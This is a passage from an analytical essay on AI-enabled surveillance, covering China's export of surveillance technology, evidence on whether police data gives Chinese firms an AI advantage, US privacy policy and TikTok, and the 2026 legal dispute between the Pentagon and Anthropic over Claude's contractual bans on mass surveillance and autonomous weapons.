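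One of their secondary findings is a problem for Frederick's argument about uncertainty. High-resolution cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest, but cameras and AI together cut the weather's effect on unrest by about half. If people feared every camera equally because they couldn't tell which ones recognized faces, cameras alone should have had some effect. Fear may still keep individuals from doing things that wouldn't appear in the news, but the public protests in these data seem to depend on what the police can actually do.

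The purchasing records end in 2019, before language models could read and sort large amounts of text. The study therefore measures what AI adds to cameras but can't show how much language models might add to censorship or to police work on messages and case files.

### Three routes abroad

Scharre told the commission that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, a figure he took from Greitens. He was more troubled by the spread of what he calls "social software," meaning the laws and norms that govern how a state uses the equipment. He described three ways China's model spreads.

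Chinese companies build or own digital infrastructure in other countries. Scharre's examples mix two problems, Chinese espionage and repression by local governments. Le Monde reported in 2018 that the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China had paid for, secretly sent data to Shanghai every night. China denied it. If the report is right, this was espionage, which can happen without any African government adopting Chinese methods. Scharre's concern that TikTok might pass data on Americans to Beijing is also about espionage. The report that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents is a better example of how Chinese surveillance spreads, because the technology served local repression.

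China also promotes its laws and norms. It has held training sessions on information policy with officials from more than 30 countries, including a two-week seminar on managing cyberspace in 2017. Scharre says restrictive media and cybersecurity laws in Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam "closely followed Chinese engagement." According to Frederick, Vietnam's draft law required service providers to give user data to the authorities without a court order. The timing is consistent with Chinese influence, but these governments may have already wanted such laws and gone to Beijing for advice.

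The last route is technical standards, which companies and governments may follow when they build equipment. In 2019, leaked documents showed that delegates to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, were considering rules for facial recognition that included storing a person's race in a database. A system built that way would make it easier to single out an ethnic group, as Chinese police do with Uyghurs. This is the least developed part of Scharre's case, since a draft standard has no effect until a standards body adopts it and someone builds equipment that follows it.

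Scharre's most detailed example is Zimbabwe, whose officials attended Chinese seminars. In 2018 the government signed a partnership with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a national facial recognition database and surveillance systems at airports, railways and bus stations. Christopher Mutsvangwa, a former ambassador to China, said the deal would help "spearhead our AI revolution." In 2021 the government adopted a cybersecurity law that Scharre describes as modeled on China's. Critics said the law undermined human rights.

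Zimbabwe illustrates how the routes through infrastructure and law can reinforce each other, since a government gains more from a facial recognition database if the law doesn't restrict its use. A signed agreement shows what a government intended, but it is weak evidence of how much of the system the government built or used. Scharre also describes Zimbabwe's government as enthusiastic about following China, so it was at least a willing buyer.

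### Buyers' demand and other sellers

One objection is that if governments buy surveillance technology because they already want to control their populations, China is meeting a demand it didn't create. On this view, the trade would continue without China, since companies in the United States and Europe also sell such tools.

The best evidence on both points builds on Steven Feldstein's 2019 survey of AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, checked the survey's 1,300 references and confirmed that 313 described an international AI deal. They then searched surveillance companies' websites and news coverage and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215. In "smart city" systems,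 which often combine cameras with traffic and policing software, China had 158 deals and Germany had 124.

The study divides importers by their score on Polity, a scale of how democratic a country's institutions are. The table gives the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies. The percentages are each exporter's share of those deals.

| Source of the technology | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
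|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 (9%) | 2.2 (26%) |
| United States | 2.4 (13%) | 0.8 (9%) |

The objection about other sellers is largely right. About three-quarters of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies came from countries other than China, and mature democracies bought more than twice as much as other countries. Many of these deals have nothing to do with repression. The dataset includes security equipment from Germany's Bosch for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's police seize drug traffickers' assets.

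China still stands out for selling surveillance AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. After allowing for each country's wealth and distance from China, Beraja and colleagues estimated that having such a government raised a country's chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI by 22 percentage points, compared with other advanced Chinese technologies. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern. The estimate for China barely changed when the economists accounted for Chinese aid, so aid doesn't seem to explain why these countries buy from China.

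Demand matters too. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest at home. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and unrest didn't increase imports of other advanced Chinese technologies. This fits the view that governments buy surveillance AI when they feel threatened, regardless of what China is promoting that year. However, the measure of unrest is very broad and counts investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

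The same purchases of Chinese technology coincided with declines in the quality of elections and other political institutions. The study can't show that the imports caused the decline, because a government that was already becoming more repressive might have bought the technology as one of several steps. But a supplier can make such a government's repression more effective even if the idea came from the buyer. Scharre's evidence better supports his description of China as a willing supplier to governments like Zimbabwe's than his implication that China turns other countries toward its model.

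### Whether surveillance gives China a lead in AI

Surveillance could also help China by giving its companies an enormous amount of police data for training AI. If the data made Chinese AI better in general, democracies would face a hard choice between protecting privacy and keeping up with China.

Scharre was more careful in the Council on Foreign Relations interview than in his book, where his comparison of data to coal or oil seems to support the worry. He said in the interview that the number of people who use a company's products matters more than a country's population. Facebook and YouTube each had more than two billion users worldwide, while China's WeChat had 1.2 billion. He also said that, unlike oil, data are not interchangeable. Better data on Chinese faces won't necessarily help a system recognize other faces, and won't help anyone train an AI fighter pilot.

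Research on Chinese companies supports most of this. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied what happened when facial recognition companies won their first police contracts, which often gave them access to surveillance video. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local government had bought more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had bought fewer. All the companies had won police work, so the money and political connections that come with a contract were less likely to explain any difference between the two groups.

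Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over the next three years than those with data-scarce ones. Police contracts seem to have helped commercial work, though they could have hurt it by taking up engineers' time. David Yang, one of the economists, suggested in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that this is because a company can use the same algorithm for police and commercial products. For example, software that follows a suspect from one street camera to another can also follow a shopper through a store.

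The benefit of the extra data looks modest. Facial recognition companies in the *AI-tocracy* dataset released an average of about 2.4 commercial products a quarter, or 28 in three years, so two more would be an increase of roughly 7 percent. Police contracts as a whole had a larger effect. In *AI-tocracy*, companies that won their first police contract after a period of high local unrest released about ten more products of all kinds within two years, an increase of 49 percent. That figure includes government software, and the contracts also brought money and experience, so the increase can't all be attributed to data. Both figures count products regardless of quality, though the 2022 study separately tracked software that recognizes faces in video, which is harder to build, as a measure of quality.

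The same companies became three times as likely to start exporting. This suggests Scharre slightly overstates the limits of training on Chinese faces, since foreign customers wanted software from companies that had done so. Chinese companies may also be making up for those limits by collecting data abroad. Frederick observed that CloudWalk's contract in Zimbabwe gave it access to part of the country's biometric data.

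In all these cases, though, the companies used what they learned from one kind of facial recognition to build and sell more of it. None of the studies tested whether police video improves language models, scientific software or weapons, and there is little reason to expect that footage of pedestrians would. China's surveillance has probably helped its companies in an industry where the state is a huge customer, without giving the country a general lead in AI. A democracy that gave its own AI companies access to police video would lose privacy and could expect somewhat better facial recognition, but there is no evidence that it would gain much else.

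## Whether democracies can compete without copying China

If surveillance gives China no general lead in AI, democracies can probably compete without watching their own people as closely. Scharre goes further and argues that openness helps democracies compete. His argument for this *democratic advantage* has three premises: companies can limit the state's abuses by refusing to cooperate, slow and contested rule-making produces better rules, and allies together outweigh China.

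### The argument and its weak points

American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can refuse to help the state, and Google's employees forced it to do so over Project Maven. The government therefore can't simply take whatever technology it wants, and Scharre concluded in *Four Battlegrounds* that such friction makes a democracy more resilient. But one company's refusal changes little if a competitor takes the contract, and companies are less free to refuse if the government can punish them for it.

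Scharre defended slow rule-making in his 2023 testimony, published by CNAS. The Chinese Communist Party can dictate how China governs a new technology. In the United States, federal, state and local governments argue over the rules with companies, academics, journalists and citizens' groups, and he expects the result to balance their interests better. One objection is that people go unprotected in the meantime. Scharre partly accepts this, because he also complained that weak regulation had let American companies collect huge amounts of personal data, and he urged Congress to hurry.

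Recent events give some support to both sides. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and they collected many Americans' messages along the way. According to Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the law expired in June 2026 because legislators couldn't agree on renewal terms. China's security services would be very unlikely to lose a power that way. But the program was still running in November, and its supporters wanted to attach a renewal to a bill that Congress had to pass, which would cut short the debate that Scharre values.

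The case for working with allies is strongest in hardware. American controls on chipmaking equipment would be much weaker without the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML. Scharre proposed a group made up of the G7 and other technology-leading democracies, such as Australia, India, Israel, the Netherlands and South Korea. Their combined wealth far exceeds China's, but that helps only when they act together, and a country whose companies would lose Chinese customers has a reason not to. They also disagree about surveillance. In her 2020 CNAS report, Kara Frederick described India as a "swing state" that seemed to be taking cues from autocracies when it made people download a contact-tracing app.

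### What CNAS authors proposed and what became law

Frederick wanted Congress to pass a national data protection law and the government to fund privacy-preserving products, which let analysts learn from data without exposing the people in it. She also proposed a State Department scorecard to help American companies judge how foreign governments might abuse their technology. Her second report, CNAS's *Democracy by Design* (2020), recommended making these human rights checks legally binding and extending export controls based on how a customer would use a product. CNAS's *The Future of the Digital Order* (2021), by a larger team, added proposals to impose sanctions and to financially support alternatives to Chinese surveillance systems. In 2023 Scharre called for labels on AI-generated media and more money for American work on technical standards.

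| Proposal | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal privacy law | Congress has not passed a comprehensive law. A 2024 law stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries. |
| Labels on AI-generated media | There is no general federal requirement. A 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent covers AI-generated ones. |
| Power over foreign-owned platforms | Congress passed a law in April 2024. |
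| Group of technology-leading democracies | No such group exists. Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. |
| Export controls on surveillance tools | Partly in place. Washington has restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies since 2019, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed controls on facial recognition. |
| Technical standards and privacy-preserving products | Federal agencies work on both, but these proposals concern funding and effort, so no single law would settle them. |

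Congress has acted most against foreign threats. Proposals to restrain American companies or agencies have made little progress, although CNAS researchers presented them as the basis for everything else. *The Future of the Digital Order* argued that the lack of national rules was already limiting America's ability to lead.

### TikTok

In 2023 Scharre recommended that Congress let the executive branch deal with threats from foreign ownership of important information and communications technology. His main example was TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. He feared that Beijing could obtain data on American users and influence what they saw. According to moderation guidelines leaked in 2019, TikTok had banned some videos about Tiananmen Square and about independence for Tibet and Taiwan.

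The 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores. It also let the president apply the same rule to other large apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 a joint venture took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent.

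The TikTok law can be seen as mirroring China or as ordinary security policy. Beijing blocks Facebook and YouTube to control what its citizens see, and American politicians who wanted TikTok gone because of its content reasoned similarly. On the other hand, the United States has long limited foreign ownership of broadcasters, and the law changed who controls TikTok without restricting what users can say. Congress debated the law in public, and a court reviewed it.

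The second answer is better on data, the justification the Supreme Court relied on. Fear of propaganda is a more dangerous justification because it gives the government a reason to decide which foreign opinions Americans may safely hear. The executive discretion Scharre asked for is also risky. Trump's delays left a platform with well over 100 million American users dependent on his goodwill for a year, which gave its owners an incentive to please the White House.

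### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best test of whether companies can restrain a democratic state. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

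The company's chief executive gave different reasons for the two bans. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, though such weapons might one day be necessary for national defense. That objection could disappear as the technology improves. He wrote that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI, so better models would make the problem worse.

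Both bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its models, so it might never have known if officials had secretly broken the agreement.

### Data the government can buy

The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that the ban on surveillance was unnecessary because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Whether they do depends on what counts as surveillance. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains the gap in these rules.

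In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location records. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended this reasoning to shorter periods. But agencies maintain that these rulings apply only when they compel a company to produce records, so they can buy similar records from a data broker without a warrant. They don't count the purchase as mass surveillance.

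The military regularly buys commercial data. In 2020 Motherboard reported that Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills were still pending in mid-2026.

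Language models make such data more useful. Older software mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number. A language model can also read unsorted posts and transcripts, guess the writer's politics and sometimes identify an anonymous author from style and content. An analyst could ask which people in a dataset were likely to attend a protest against immigration raids or to organize an anti-abortion rally. But in one study, five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent, so an analyst who relied on them might put harmless people on a watchlist.

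The Pentagon has the data, and models could analyze it in this way, but Just Security doesn't show that the Pentagon has used them to profile Americans. The article relies partly on the example of a Vietnam War-era Army intelligence program that kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, many of them civil rights and antiwar activists.

### The designation and the courts

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant to keep compromised products out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon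 had based the designation on two statutes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The designation also did not meet the requirements of the first statute, section 3252 of the military procurement code. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

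The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 under a broader 2018 law on supply-chain security. The judges held, by two votes to one, that a company can pose a risk without bad intentions if it can change a product so that it no longer does what the military needs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority: the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote "kill switch," but it shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

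Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at subversion and deception, and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The two decisions can coexist because the statutes define the risk differently, but the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. That inference is reasonable, since the company had argued for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 and the Pentagon had still given it work, but it is bad for the democratic advantage. On this view, the Constitution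 gives a company much less protection for refusing to take part in military surveillance than for criticizing it, even though refusing is what would limit the state.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November.

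### Scharre and Neuberger on who should decide

At a CNAS event in March, Scharre called the designation an act of "retribution," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). He said the government had created the label for foreign technology that might allow espionage or sabotage, and had used it against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. He said applying it to an American company over a disagreement was unprecedented.

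Anne Neuberger, a CNAS board member and former deputy national security adviser, was more critical of Anthropic. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), she wrote that the company had "overreached" by seeking restrictions beyond those in law. She argued that Congress and the courts should set the limits, because a private company isn't accountable for protecting the country, and that Anthropic should have asked Congress to change the law. But she also said that officials must ask whether a practice is wise as well as lawful. She didn't see why the Pentagon wanted to use AI to analyze commercial data on Americans, since looking for unknown terrorists at home is normally the FBI's job.

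A company can overreach in a negotiation and the government can still punish it too harshly. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Judge Lin accepted that it was free to do so. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for barring defense contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth initially did.

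Neuberger is right that companies can't be relied on to protect civil liberties, since an executive can drop a restriction as easily as adopt one. But Congress, which she recommends going through, has been able to act for years, and the Senate didn't take up the bill on commercial data. If Congress doesn't act and suppliers aren't allowed to object, officials alone decide whether a lawful practice is wise.

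Anthropic's refusal also did little to keep the technology from the Pentagon. In May, the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but it is unclear whether the ban covers purchased data. Anthropic's refusal did draw public attention to the gap in the law and bring the government's conduct before two courts. Companies' freedom to refuse is therefore more useful for drawing scrutiny to the government than for restraining it.

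### Surveillance at home since 2025

Since Trump returned to office in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has expanded much faster than the Pentagon, which isn't the main agency watching people inside the United States. That July, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, nearly $30 billion for enforcement, about three times its usual annual budget, and another $45 billion for detention. Customs and Border Protection received about $6.2 billion for border technology, including surveillance equipment and a biometric system to record people entering and leaving the country. The agencies can spend this money until September 2029.

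ICE had already agreed in April 2025 to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. These sums are an imperfect measure of surveillance, because ICE spends most of its money on staff, transport and other enforcement. But more officers with better software can act on far more of the data that DHS holds.

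Rivalry with China explains little of this. Congress provided the money to enforce immigration law, and ICE would have wanted software to find people for deportation even if China had no AI industry. Counterterrorism explains another part, and there the foreign threat is not China. In 2025 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, a directive on domestic terrorism that, according to Just Security, calls for investigations of American organizations and funders over their political views. The administration has also designated alleged antifa groups in Europe and Palestinian nonprofits as terrorist organizations, which makes it easier to use foreign intelligence powers against Americans with some connection to them.

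Competition with China is more relevant to the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted AI, which was part of a strategy to adopt the technology quickly. The risk is that one agency acquires a powerful tool for war and another part of the government finds a reason to use it at home. In 2025 Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities to police protests, so the separation between military and domestic work is less secure than Neuberger's remark about the FBI implies.

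### Whether talk of competition weakens safeguards

Critics of race language argue that it makes every safeguard look like a handicap, a criticism also made in the Lawfare article that quoted Hegseth's claim that "speed wins." Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which required "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, fits this criticism. One of its headings replaced "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." In June Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties but doesn't explain how agencies should ensure this. However, an administration that dislikes regulation might have done all this even without a foreign rival.

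War may weaken safeguards more directly than rivalry does. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered Anthropic's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict." That conflict was with Iran, but a long competition with China could have a similar effect if judges came to treat it as a permanent emergency.

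The CNAS writers reply that competition is a reason to protect civil liberties. Neuberger wrote that a country that gives up its democratic values to win has lost what it was fighting for. Frederick wanted a strong American privacy law partly so that other countries would have a better model than China's. Scharre said in his 2023 testimony that "our work begins at home." This argument is coherent and might persuade legislators who care more about China than about privacy. So far, it has persuaded Congress to stop brokers from selling Americans' location records to Beijing, but the Pentagon can still buy them.
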